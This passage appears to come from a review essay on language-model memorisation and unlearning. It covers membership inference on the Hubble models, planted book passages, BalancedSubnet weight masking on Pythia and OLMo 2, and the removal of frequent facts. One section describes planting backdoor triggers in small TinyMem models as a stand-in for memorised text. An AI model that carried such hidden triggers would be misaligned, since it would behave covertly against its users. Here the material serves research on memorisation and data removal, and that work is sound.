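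Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest method is to measure the model's loss on the text and guess that it was included if the loss is low. The usual score for such a method, AUC, is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen text that was left out. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

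Many earlier benchmarks compared articles from before a model's training cutoff with articles from after it, so a method could do well just by recognising dates. Hubble avoids this because its texts with zero copies in the training data come from the same sources as the planted texts. The table gives the scores of the loss method for models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Planted text | Model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
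|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book passages | 1B | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.552 | 0.730 | 0.999 |
| Book passages | 8B | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Biographies | 1B | 0.506 | 0.557 | 0.696 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| Biographies | 8B | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Exam questions | 1B | 0.499 | 0.524 | 0.575 | 0.748 | 1.000 |
| Exam questions | 8B | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

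The 8B model memorises text at lower copy counts than the 1B model. Its scores for 16 copies are close to or above the 1B model's scores for 64, so the larger model needed roughly a quarter as many copies of these texts to reach similar scores. Wei and colleagues found that the difference between the models was in the same direction in all their other memorisation tests.

For texts with a single copy, every score is near chance. The standard 8B model, which had trained on none of the planted texts, scored 0.522 on single-copy book passages because of chance differences between the groups. The model that had trained on them once scored only 0.539. MinK%++, a more elaborate method, did best overall, but its highest score for single copies was 0.58. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation in which the main methods also scored near chance on Pythia, though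 that evaluation lacked copy counts for each text.

This limits what anyone can verify about unlearning. If the loss does not show whether a model trained on a text that appeared once, it cannot show whether an unlearning method has removed that text. Averages over many texts are more sensitive, which is how Lesci and colleagues could detect the effects of single exposures, but a person who requests deletion of their data usually has only a few texts to average over.

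### A larger corpus dilutes planted text

The 500-billion-token training corpus contained the same planted texts, with the same numbers of copies, as the 100-billion-token corpus. On nearly all tests, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies for models trained on the larger corpus. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend it as a way to reduce the risk from sensitive data.

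They conclude that the risk depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, that a fixed number of copies has less effect in a larger corpus. If only relative frequency mattered, 16 copies in the smaller corpus (one per 6.3 billion tokens) would have about the same effect as 64 copies in the larger one (one per 7.8 billion). The models could be used to test this, but the paper reports no such test. A larger corpus also spreads the copies further apart and leaves more training after a typical copy, so several processes could contribute to the smaller effect.

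Dilution works only if the added data does not contain the text in question, but a developer who collects five times as much web text will also collect more sensitive texts and more copies of the popular ones. Training on the larger dataset also requires five times as much computing.

The two corpus sizes also help with a problem in Pythia, where larger models always have fewer training tokens per parameter. Here the ratios are fairly close, at about 83 tokens per parameter for the 1B model trained on 100 billion tokens and about 60 for the 8B model trained on 500 billion. But the planted text is five times as diluted in the larger model's corpus, which works against memorisation. If the 8B model still memorised more, that would be strong evidence that size itself increases memorisation.

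### Text planted early or late

For the timing experiment, Wei and colleagues trained six 1B models on 100 billion tokens and planted the texts in only one part of each run. That part was a different half of training for two of the models and a different quarter for the other four.

The model with planted text only in the first quarter of training had largely forgotten it by the end, even though some texts had 256 copies. Across checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps, its memorisation scores rose while it was training on the copies, peaked after the last ones, and then fell. The model with planted text only in the last quarter memorised more than the one with copies spread over the whole run.

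These results support Lesci and colleagues in the earlier dispute over timing and extend their finding to texts with many copies. All four quarter-length runs fitted the copies into the same amount of training, so the spacing of the copies cannot explain the difference between the first and last quarters. The learning rate, which was much lower in the last quarter, could still explain part of it. The comparison between the last quarter and the whole run is less clear, because the copies in the last quarter were both later and closer together.

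"Forgotten" here means only that the tests no longer detected the text, and Wei and colleagues describe all their tests as lower bounds on what a model has memorised.

### Different tests detect memorisation at different counts

In the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, planting four copies of a Wikipedia passage had a statistically significant effect on the loss. But when the model was tested on continuing a passage word for word, an effect first appeared at 16 copies. On some of the standard tests, a single planted copy of a question raised accuracy.

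For biographies, the result also depends on how much of the biography is in the prompt. After training on 16 copies, the same 8B model gave a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but accuracy was much lower when it contained only the person's name. The models could complete a long identification number when given everything before it in the biography, but not when given the name alone. Someone who tested unlearning using only names would wrongly conclude that the number was never stored.

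Models can also learn facts from differently worded versions of a text. Wei and colleagues trained two further models on reworded biographies instead of exact copies. When the prompt contained everything except one fact, the 8B model chose the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 100% after training on exact copies. But when the prompt contained only the name, it did better than the model trained on exact copies. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further on invented news stories and other documents. The models learned facts better from these varied documents than from plain lists of the same facts. A count of exact duplicates can therefore underestimate how often a model has encountered a fact.

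### Planted books in other models

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) planted book passages in the training data of models with 1B, 3B and 8B parameters. They trained the models on 83 billion tokens, about 2% of which came from 8,192-token passages repeated between 1 and 128 times. The passages were from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. They measured overlap between the model's output and the true continuation using Rouge-L, which is about 0.18 for unrelated passages and 1 for an exact match.

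Substantial recall began at about 64 copies in the 1B model, 32 in the 3B model and 16 in the 8B model. The 8B model therefore needed about a quarter as many copies as the 1B model, which matches the pattern in Hubble's membership scores, although the texts and tests differ. At 128 copies, the average Rouge-L was 0.74 for the 1B model and 0.97 for the 8B model.

Recall was strongest when the prompt came from the very beginning of a training sequence, and fell sharply when the prompt started even a little later. Xu and colleagues then replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each copy with unrelated text. Word-for-word recall of the remainder stayed at the level for unrelated passages, even after 128 copies. Yet the 8B model's perplexity on the remainder was about 82 after one copy and 3.6 after 128, so it had clearly learned a great deal about the text.

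Hubble's planted texts also usually come after unrelated text, but its models can recite the ones repeated many times. This may be because Hubble puts a document marker before each planted text, while the altered sequences had no marker at the join.

*Apertus* (2025) used the same method for a multilingual suite with 8B and 70B models, planting Gutenberg passages 1 to 128 times during the first three of five training stages. Recall stayed at about 0.18 for both sizes, the same as for unrelated text. Taken alone, this would suggest that the 70B model memorises no more than the 8B model.

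The more likely explanation is Goldfish loss, which Apertus used to leave about 2% of tokens out of its training loss. When Xu and colleagues left out the same share of tokens, their 8B model's scores stayed below 0.4 after 128 copies, while most were above 0.95 without the method. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that Goldfish loss also reduced memorisation almost to the level of unseen text in 70B and 405B models, but that experiment left out about half of the tokens.

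Dilution and timing probably contributed as well. Apertus trained on about 180 times as much text as the models in Xu and colleagues' experiment, and the planting stopped well before training ended. The number of copies the models saw is also less certain than in Hubble, because they may not have used all the data prepared for each stage. Without an Apertus model trained in the ordinary way, nobody can tell how much each of these factors mattered.

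How a model trains on each copy also matters. In fill-in-the-middle training, which is common for models that write code, the training program moves a middle section of a document to the end so that the model learns to fill gaps. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) studied its effect on memorisation by training two 3B models on the same sources, one in this way and one on text in the usual order. They divided 33,720 book excerpts into 12 groups, with between 1 and 128 copies of each excerpt depending on its group, and balanced the groups so that they were equally hard for an earlier model to predict.

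A 32-token passage counted as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it exactly. The ordinary model had 3,279 such passages and the fill-in-the-middle model had 2,230. But among passages copied 128 times, the fill-in-the-middle model had more extractable ones, and it also scored slightly higher on partial matches overall. With longer passages, it needed more copies to overtake the ordinary model. This is likely because the program cut each copy at different points, so the model did not train on the same arrangement every time.

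Von Arx and Dieudonné also trained 1B versions. Exact extraction was too rare in these models to compare the two methods, so they compared partial matches instead and found the same pattern as at 3B. Comparisons across sizes often have this problem, because a strict test that works for the larger model may find almost nothing in the smaller one.

### The limits of two sizes

Hubble provides strong evidence that the 8B model memorises more than the 1B model under the same recipe, but two sizes are too few to show the shape of a trend. Above 8B, the number of copies needed for memorisation could keep falling at the same rate, level off or drop suddenly. As with the larger Pythia models, there is also only one run for each combination of size and data, so the role of chance is unknown.

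The 8B model is also deeper than the 1B model, with 36 layers instead of 16. Wei and colleagues trained additional 1B models with 8 and 32 layers, adjusting the width to keep the number of parameters about the same. The deeper model memorised slightly more, so depth may account for a small part of the difference between the 1B and 8B models.

Even with three model sizes, extrapolating to larger models is uncertain. Xu and colleagues extrapolate from their three models that a 70B model might memorise a passage after two or three copies. But they tested only powers of two, so a threshold reported as 16 copies could lie anywhere between 8 and 16. Allowing for this in their smallest and largest models, a straight line on logarithmic axes gives a threshold of about one to eight copies at 70B. Their 8B model was also trained with ten times the weight decay of the smaller two and a lower learning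 rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

There is even less evidence on timing, because Hubble's timing runs cover only 1B-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The six runs take about 6,800 GPU-hours, and would take about 46,000 at 8B. In Pythia, larger models retained the effect of a text for longer than the smallest one did. Placing sensitive text early in training may therefore protect it less well in an 8B model than in the 1B models that Wei and colleagues tested, and even less well in the much larger models that companies deploy.

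## Whether unlearning methods developed on small models work on Pythia

Every unlearning method has settings to tune, and each attempt on a model with billions of parameters takes a lot of computing. Developing the method on very small models and then applying only the promising versions to large ones takes less computing. In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (October 2024, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025), Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues tested whether this works. They compared 17 ways of reducing memorisation on models with fewer than 10 million parameters, then applied eight of them to Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B.

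### TinyMem and its planted errors

The small models, a suite called TinyMem, use the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers. One family was trained on number sequences, and its models have 418,000 to 3.2 million parameters. The other was trained on Wikipedia text, and its models have 6.8 to 9.6 million. Most of the parameters in the Wikipedia models are embeddings, so the largest has eight times as many layers as the smallest but only 1.4 times as many parameters.

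Each number sequence follows a rule, such as adding 7 every time. A model that has learned the rule will continue the sequence correctly, so if it produces a planted error instead, it has probably stored that error. The researchers planted two kinds of error:

- **Noise** shifts some numbers up or down by one, so that 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 might become 7, 14, 21, 29, 35. In Wikipedia text, it replaces a token with its neighbour in the model's numbered vocabulary, which is usually unrelated. The model has memorised a noisy sequence if, given the first 50 tokens of the clean version, it continues with the next 50 tokens of the noisy one.
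- **A backdoor** is a trigger that makes the model repeat one fixed token. If the trigger is 21 and the fixed token is 2, the sequence becomes 7, 14, 21, 2, 2.

Noise is a better stand-in for memorised text than backdoors are. The researchers tested the number models' backdoors on sequences held out of training, so a high score means that the model has learned a general rule about the trigger rather than stored a particular sequence.

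They edited models at four points in training, which for the Wikipedia models with noise came after 10, 40, 70 and 100 passes through the data. These models had therefore trained up to 100 times on a sequence planted once, whereas Pythia models make one or about one and a half passes through their data.

The practical case for TinyMem is strong because each experiment took about a tenth as much compute as one on Pythia. Sakarvadia and colleagues ran roughly 103,000 experiments on TinyMem and about 1,200 on Pythia.

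### Removing neurons and removing weights

Three of the 17 approaches change the original training to discourage memorisation, but they were slow and mostly failed. Another three fine-tune the finished model, and these did better than the paper's conclusions suggest. In the 4-layer Wikipedia model with noise, fine-tuning on clean text cut memorisation from 13% to zero and lowered perplexity from 56.9 to 51.7, but took about an hour. BalancedSubnet, the best of the new unlearning methods, also cut memorisation to zero, in a minute and a half, and left perplexity at 57.2. Sakarvadia and colleagues applied only unlearning methods to Pythia, so their results do not show whether fine-tuning would have damaged Pythia less.

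All 11 unlearning methods delete parts of the model that seem responsible for the memorised text. Some delete neurons, units that each combine many incoming numbers into one and pass the result on. Others delete individual weights, the parameters that set how strongly one number affects another. In the feed-forward part of Pythia 2.8B, each neuron has 2,560 incoming and 2,560 outgoing weights. Deleting a neuron disables all 5,120 weights, including any that other text depends on, while deleting a single weight leaves the rest of the neuron working.

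*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark by Chang and colleagues, which is the source of the neuron methods. In that benchmark, deleting the neurons behind one memorised text often affected other memorised texts too. Editing individual weights allows more precise changes, but there are far more weights than neurons to choose from.

### How BalancedSubnet chooses weights

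BalancedSubnet learns a mask, which is a list of weights to delete. It needs a set of memorised sequences and a set of other text, and works as follows:

1. Give every weight a random score.
2. Temporarily set the weights with the highest scores to zero, and leave the others at their original values.
3. Run this reduced model on a mixture of memorised and other text, and calculate the loss on each.
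4. Adjust the scores, but not the weights, to raise the loss on memorised text and lower it on other text.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of passes, then delete the highest-scoring weights permanently.

Step 4 needs an approximation because a tiny change in one score usually doesn't change which weights are deleted, so the loss doesn't show whether to raise or lower the score. The method calculates the adjustment as if deletion were gradual, a technique called the straight-through estimator.

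The quantity that the scores minimise is

$$w\,L_{\text{other}} - (1-w)\,L_{\text{memorised}}$$

where each L is a loss and w sets the balance between them. Dividing by 1 − w turns this into gradient ascent on the forget set plus a retain term, with α = w/(1 − w). The three values of w that the researchers tried, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, correspond to an α of 1, 2.3 and 9. Ordinary gradient ascent can change every parameter freely, whereas BalancedSubnet can only keep or delete each one.

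Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.4 on memorised text and by 0.1 on other text (invented figures). With w = 0.5, the deletion changes the total by 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, so the method favours it. With w = 0.9, the change is 0.09 − 0.04 = +0.05, so the method favours keeping the weight.

The published steps rank weights within each layer, but the paper attributes the method's success to ranking them across the whole model. Anyone reproducing the method should check which ranking the code uses.

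### Results on Pythia

For each Pythia model, Sakarvadia and colleagues used 505 passages that Chang and colleagues had collected because the model could nearly reconstruct them. Sakarvadia and colleagues applied a stricter test, in which the model had to produce the next 40 tokens exactly when given the first 32. The original 2.8B model passed on 53.47% of its passages and the 6.9B model on 89.31%. Because the passages were selected this way, these percentages do not show how much of the training data each model memorised.

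The table gives results for six of the eight methods on the fully trained models. "Left" is the percentage of listed passages that the edited model could still reproduce, and "perplexity" is the percentage rise in perplexity. The TinyMem column is for the 4-layer Wikipedia model with noise, where all six methods cut memorisation to 0.3% or less.

| Method | Deletes | TinyMem: perplexity | 2.8B: left | 2.8B: perplexity | 6.9B: left | 6.9B: perplexity |
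|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Neurons | +4 | 8.91 | +27 | 7.13 | +31 |
| Slimming | Neurons | +9 | 31.88 | +6 | 58.02 | +3 |
| Greedy | Weights | +25 | 4.36 | +47 | 1.39 | +78 |
| Durable | Weights | +3 | 6.93 | +61 | 6.14 | +70 |
| Subnet | Weights | +6 | 9.90 | +37 | 3.17 | +51 |
| BalancedSubnet | Weights | +1 | 9.11 | +5 | 6.53 | +17 |

BalancedSubnet, the method that worked best on the small TinyMem models, also worked best on Pythia. It removed most of the memorisation from both the 2.8B and 6.9B models, and damaged them much less than any other method that removed as much. The edits took about 1.5 minutes on the 2.8B model and 4 minutes on the 6.9B model.

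Results on the small models were a poor guide to how much a method would damage Pythia or how much memorised text it would remove. Durable, which deletes the weights with the largest gradients on memorised text, raised perplexity by only 3% in TinyMem but by 61% and 70% in the two Pythia models. Slimming removed all the noise from the TinyMem model but left well over half of the memorised passages in both Pythia models. Results on backdoors were no better a guide, since every method except BalancedSubnet left at least 93% of them in the 4-layer Wikipedia model, although most of the same methods removed text from Pythia fairly well.

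Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that deleting weights reduces memorisation better than deleting neurons. That holds on average in their tests, but Activations, which deletes neurons, removed about as much memorisation as BalancedSubnet, which deletes weights. Subnet, which is BalancedSubnet without the term that protects other text, did far more damage than BalancedSubnet. The protective term therefore seems to matter more than whether a method deletes neurons or weights.

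BalancedSubnet also deleted more weights than the other methods. Subnet and BalancedSubnet removed roughly 2–10% of Pythia's weights, while most weight-based methods removed less than 0.01%. In the 2.8B model, even 2% is about 55 million weights, which is a lot to remove for 505 short passages. This seems hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the edit as precise.

The researchers also edited checkpoints from steps 36,000, 72,000 and 108,000, as well as the final models at step 143,000. BalancedSubnet's results were similar at all four, so the method does not require a fully trained model. However, these checkpoints come from the same run. The researchers also tuned the settings again for each one, so the result does not show that settings chosen at one checkpoint would work at another.

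### What the edit cost at each size

BalancedSubnet's edit raised perplexity from 21.98 to 23.02 (about 5%) in the 2.8B model and from 19.46 to 22.73 (about 17%) in the 6.9B model. Sakarvadia and colleagues say that the method keeps perplexity close to its original value. That is reasonable for the smaller model but generous for the larger one, whose perplexity after editing was worse than that of the unedited 2.8B model.

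Unlearning did more than three times as much damage to the 6.9B model as to the 2.8B model, but some of the extra damage may come from removing more text. BalancedSubnet stopped the 6.9B model from reciting 418 passages, a 93% drop in memorisation, and the 2.8B model from reciting 224, an 83% drop.

The rule for choosing settings makes a fairer comparison possible. For each method and model, the researchers picked the run with the lowest value of

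$$\text{score} = \%\,\text{change in memorisation} + \%\,\text{change in perplexity}$$

The best score for BalancedSubnet was −83.0 + 4.7 = −78.3 at 2.8B and −92.7 + 16.8 = −75.9 at 6.9B. A 6.9B run that reduced memorisation by 83% and raised perplexity by less than 7.1% would have scored below −75.9, and the researchers would have picked it. So with the settings they tried, any 6.9B run that reduced memorisation by 83% must have raised perplexity by at least 7.1%, compared with 4.7% at 2.8B. For the same reduction in memorisation, perplexity does seem to have risen more in the larger model, but perhaps not by much.

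Even this is weak evidence of a trend with size, because it covers only two sizes, each with one training run and its own list of passages. Pythia has smaller models between TinyMem's 9.6 million parameters and 2.8 billion, but Sakarvadia and colleagues did not test them.

BalancedSubnet also had an advantage in tuning. The researchers listed 72 combinations of settings for it, 24 for Subnet, 5 for Activations and only one for Greedy, which was very slow. They chose the best run using the same measures they report, so a developer with time for only one or two attempts would probably get worse results. Because they tuned each Pythia model separately, the experiment shows that the method transfers from small models to large ones, but not that its settings do.

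### Memorised text and general language ability

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, suggest why deleting memorised text damages a model. They continued training Pythia checkpoints in pairs, one model on the original data and the other on the same data with new passages inserted at regular intervals. The passages came from web pages newer than the Pile, so the first model had never trained on them and served as a control.

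Better models memorised more. Later checkpoints memorised longer stretches than earlier ones from the same number of repetitions, and the 2.8B model memorised more from 20 repetitions than the 160M model did from 40. Passages with shuffled tokens were usually harder to memorise. These results suggest that a model uses what it has learned about language to store a text.

Huang and colleagues then found that the 160M control model correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the memorised passages, so those tokens required no memorisation. For the other tokens, they copied internal signals from the model that had memorised a passage into the control model, which sometimes made the control model produce the next memorised token. In most layers, more than half of these successes still occurred when that layer used the control model's own weights, which had learned to do this processing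 from ordinary text.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues say that unlearning often makes a model worse overall because memorised passages rely on weights that ordinary text also uses, so deleting those weights harms both. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is narrow. The copied signals could produce only the next one or two memorised tokens, and the success rate was close to zero by the fourth token. The experiment also used a much smaller model than those BalancedSubnet edited.

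*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) raises doubts about using planted errors as a substitute for real text. They trained small models on children's stories. In one dataset they repeated 100 ordinary stories 128 times, and in another they attached strings of random tokens to 100 stories and repeated those. When they deleted the neurons linked to the repeated material, removing ordinary stories harmed the models' general performance more than removing random strings.

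TinyMem's noise is more like the random strings, while the text that Pythia memorises is mostly ordinary writing, such as licences and religious texts. This could be why BalancedSubnet's edit raised perplexity by 1% for noise in TinyMem but by 5% and 17% in Pythia. It can't be the whole explanation, because backdoors are just as artificial as noise, and removing them from the TinyMem model raised perplexity by 14%.

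Ghosal and colleagues instead propose reserving some neurons for each repeated sequence during training, so that developers can delete those neurons afterwards. This doesn't help with models that have already been trained without the method. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the neurons closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen text, and general predictions were no worse than with standard training.

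### Recitation from altered prompts

Huang and colleagues tested other unlearning methods on GPT-Neo 125M to see how much an exact-match test can miss. They used passages with a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation, and made about 1,000 altered prompts for each passage by starting or ending the prompt at a different point or replacing a word with a similar one.

After gradient ascent, the model reproduced an average of 19 tokens of a passage when given the original prompt, but 35 when given the best prompt with a shifted position. For gradient ascent and a method that fine-tunes only a few weights, the share of passages that the researchers could extract in full rose from 22% to 56%. The best of 1,000 prompts will always do at least a little better than one, but a model is unlikely to produce 50 correct tokens by luck. Deleting neurons prevented extraction better, with the average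 rising from 4 tokens to 14, though the model often produced repetitive text instead.

### BalancedSubnet on OLMo 2

The closest thing to a replication is *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Goodfire. It applied BalancedSubnet to OLMo 2 models with 1B and 7B parameters. The mask was trained on one set of memorised web passages and tested on others and on memorised historical quotations.

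| | 1B before | 1B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out web passages recited | 98.5% | 3.0% | 99.9% | 6.0% |
| Historical quotations recited | 98.5% | 57.0% | 99.9% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text | 23.19 | 25.41 | 19.04 | 23.59 |

Perplexity again rose more in the larger model, by about 24% at 7B compared with 10% at 1B. Both models started with nearly all of the passages memorised, which avoids one of the problems with the Pythia comparison. But Merullo and colleagues chose settings to give BalancedSubnet a similar perplexity to the methods they compared it with, so the size of the rise partly reflects that choice.

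The paper treats the quotations that the models could still recite as a weakness of BalancedSubnet, which makes sense if a developer wants to stop all recitation. If the request is to delete particular texts, the drop in recitation of the held-out web passages is the greater concern. A reference model would still recite most of those passages, because they would still be in its training data, so BalancedSubnet removed much that the request did not cover.

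When given the start of a memorised passage, the edited 7B model also often repeated the word "measure" over and over, instead of writing an ordinary continuation as a reference model would. Anyone who saw that output could guess that something had been removed. BalancedSubnet resisted altered prompts better than the methods Huang and colleagues tested, though, with the average match rising from 4.6 tokens to 9.8.

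Average scores also hid some large losses. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, the edited 7B model's average fell only from 49.9% to 46.3%, but its score fell from 84.0% to 66.4% on questions about sport and from 62.4% to 45.6% on counting objects. Sakarvadia and colleagues measured only perplexity on Pythia, so they could have missed similar losses there.

Merullo and colleagues' own method removes the parts of the weights that, averaged over many texts, have little effect on the loss. It needs no forget set, although they used memorised passages to decide which layers to edit. At 7B it cut recitation of the quotations to 16.1%, with slightly lower perplexity than BalancedSubnet. But accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems fell from 67.5% to 44.7%, compared with 61.0% after BalancedSubnet. The model also often lost the ability to recall rare facts. These losses suggest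 that recitation shares some mechanisms with arithmetic and factual recall.

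## Whether frequently seen facts are harder to remove as models grow

Deleting a passage can stop a model from reciting it, but the facts in it may also appear in thousands of differently worded texts. Krishnan and colleagues tested whether the facts that appear most often in a model's training data are the hardest to remove. They trained small models on invented biographies, which let them control how often each person appeared, and then tried to remove real facts from OLMo-7B.

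### Invented people at four model sizes

Krishnan and colleagues generated 10,000 people, each with a random birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and workplace. A program turned each person's details into a six-sentence biography, choosing each sentence from 50 templates, and into six questions with answers. They divided the people into four groups and trained GPT-2 models with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters on the data.

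| Group | Share of people | Biographies per person | Questions in training | Role in unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain | 50% | 1 | Yes | Keeps other abilities intact |
| High-count | 16.7% | 10 | No | Removal |
| Low-count | 16.7% | 1 | No | Removal |
| Utility | 16.6% | 1 | No | Check for damage |

The models learned how to answer questions from the retain group's questions, but to answer one about anyone else, they had to use what they had learned from that person's biography. After 100 passes through the data, the models scored about 99% at completing biographies and about 80% on the unseen questions. They learned the high-count people faster, but by the end the groups had similar scores.

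Because every detail was random, people who appeared often were no more famous than the others, and their details were no easier to guess. This avoids most of the problems with comparing well-known and obscure real facts.

### Three ways to suppress an answer

For unlearning, Krishnan and colleagues trained the models on questions about one detail at a time, such as the employer. The forget set contained only questions and answers, not biographies. They compared three forget losses, each combined with ordinary training on the retain group's questions.

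Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the correct answer and has no natural stopping point. SimNPO, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, introduced, also lowers that probability but pushes less hard as it falls. For a question x and answer y, its loss is

$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Here π(y|x) is the model's probability for the whole answer, |y| is the number of tokens in it, and σ is now the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The settings β and γ control how the push weakens. Dividing by |y| stops long answers from dominating. With γ = 0, which Krishnan and colleagues used for the small models, the formula simplifies to

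$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+q^{\beta}\right)$$

where q is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The loss approaches zero as q does, so unlike the loss in gradient ascent it has a lower limit.

How much this matters depends on β, which Krishnan and colleagues set to 0.1 for the small models. At that value, SimNPO still pushes about 77% as hard as gradient ascent when q has fallen to 0.01, and 57% as hard at 0.0001. The two methods are therefore similar in these experiments, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated methods would be.

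SimNPO revises NPO (negative preference optimization), which lowers each answer's probability relative to the original model's. Fan and colleagues found that NPO applies too little unlearning to strongly memorised answers and too much to weakly memorised ones. They designed SimNPO to correct this, so it is a fairer test of whether frequent facts are harder to remove.

Refusal training instead uses the ordinary training loss to teach the model to reply "I don't know". It never directly lowers the probability of the fact in any other context.

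### Failing the question but completing the biography

Krishnan and colleagues tested each model by asking it questions and by giving it the start of a biography to complete. Suppose the training data include this biography of an invented person: "Nora Jane Whitlock was born on May 3, 1987. She was raised in Benton. She enrolled in Lakeside College. She studied chemistry at university. She built a career at Norfield Motors." The probabilities in the table are also invented.

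| Prompt | Probability of "Norfield Motors" before unlearning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Which company did Nora Jane Whitlock work for? | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| The biography up to "She built a career at" | 0.99 | 0.85 |

After unlearning, the model names a different company when asked the question, so an evaluator who used only questions would report success even though the model still completes the biography correctly.

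This can happen because the forget loss lowers the probability of "Norfield Motors" only when it follows the question. An update that mostly changes how the model handles questions can leave the link between Whitlock and the company in place for other prompts. The biography also gives the model more clues, including her birthday, home town and college. Models in Hubble also recalled details much better when prompted with a nearly complete biography than with a name alone.

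### Results by frequency and size

In the 20M model, gradient ascent on employers reduced the question score to below 20% for both groups. The biography score fell much less for high-count people, who kept about 20 points more than low-count people. Unlearning also affected the utility group, which it was not aimed at. Their question scores fell by 25% and their biography scores by only 10%.

People mentioned often in the training data were harder to remove at all four model sizes, with both gradient ascent and SimNPO. Refusal training did not show this difference because it barely reduced biography completion for anyone.

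The gap between the two tests also widened as the models grew. Larger models stopped answering the questions but kept more of the biographies. If the unlearning had erased the information, both scores should have been low, as they would be for a reference model never trained on those biographies. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that complete erasure becomes harder as models grow.

Krishnan and colleagues report that larger models keep more biography information about both high-count and low-count people, and that the difference between the two groups persists at every size. This does not establish that frequency matters more in larger models, which would require the difference to grow with size. All facts could be harder to erase from larger models without frequent facts becoming relatively harder.

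### Other explanations for the size trend

Krishnan and colleagues also used gentler unlearning settings for the larger models. The learning rate was 0.0002 for the 20M and 50M models and 0.00008 for the 124M and 210M models, and the weight on the retain loss was 20 for the smaller pair and 25 for the larger pair. Larger models often need lower learning rates, so the choice is reasonable, but smaller updates with a stronger retain term could suppress the answers while changing less of everything else in the model. The fairest comparisons are therefore within each pair, where the settings were the same.

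Another possibility is that larger models keep the skill of answering questions more separate from the skill of completing biographies. An update based only on questions would then leave more of the biographies intact. The update would still fail to erase the facts, but adding biographies to the forget set might fix this. In that case, the result would show a weakness in this forget set, and facts would not necessarily be harder to remove from larger models with a better one.

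The scores also don't show how much probability a model gives the correct answer. A model that gives the right employer a probability of 0.9999 and one that gives it 0.95 both complete the biography correctly, but the first model's probability has to fall further before it names another company. High-count people may have started with higher probabilities even though both groups scored about 99%.

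The experiment changed the variety of wording as well as frequency, because the ten biographies of each high-count person were worded differently. The completion test also used new wordings, so high-count people may have kept higher scores partly because the models had learned to recognise their details in many sentences.

### Real facts in OLMo-7B

Krishnan and colleagues tested the removal of real facts on Ai2's instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B. They collected questions about capitals, book authors and general knowledge, then counted how often each question's subject and answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma, the model's pretraining data. They sorted the facts into low, medium and high counts and removed up to 100 low-count or high-count facts, using the medium group as the retain set.

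| Questions | Median count, low group | Median count, high group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Book authors | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |
| General knowledge | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |

These counts require access to the training data. Without it, researchers have to estimate frequency from a proxy such as Wikipedia traffic, which may not match what the model trained on. In Ai2's *Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025), Mosbach explains that the team also needed a model that performed ordinary tasks well enough for damage to be measurable, and that OLMo met both requirements.

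Low-count facts were easier to remove for a similar loss of general ability. Krishnan and colleagues tested the model with reworded questions, and also showed it questions with their correct answers and asked whether each answer was true. The model often still answered the reworded questions about high-count facts correctly. When it did not, its score on the true-or-false test still stayed above 99% of its original value. The pattern was less clear for book authors, where the difference between high-count and low-count facts appeared in the generated answers after gradient ascent but mainly in the true-or-false test after refusal training.

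The true-or-false test included only true statements, so a model that always answered "true" would get a perfect score. This cannot fully explain the results, since scores on low-count facts did fall, but adding false statements would make it clearer how much the model still knew.

Results also differed across tests of general ability. The model got worse at answering questions in its own words, especially without examples in the prompt. Its scores hardly changed on two multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities of given answers, so a developer who used only those two would miss most of the damage.

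The OLMo experiment supports the effect of frequency at 7 billion parameters, but it can't show whether the size trend in the small models continues. OLMo-7B differs from them in training data, design and fine-tuning, and the researchers used different tests, so placing all five models on one curve would attribute these differences to size. It would be better to remove the same facts from the 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B models in OLMo 2 and check whether the difference between rare and frequent facts grows with model size.

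### Frequency and other traits of well-known facts

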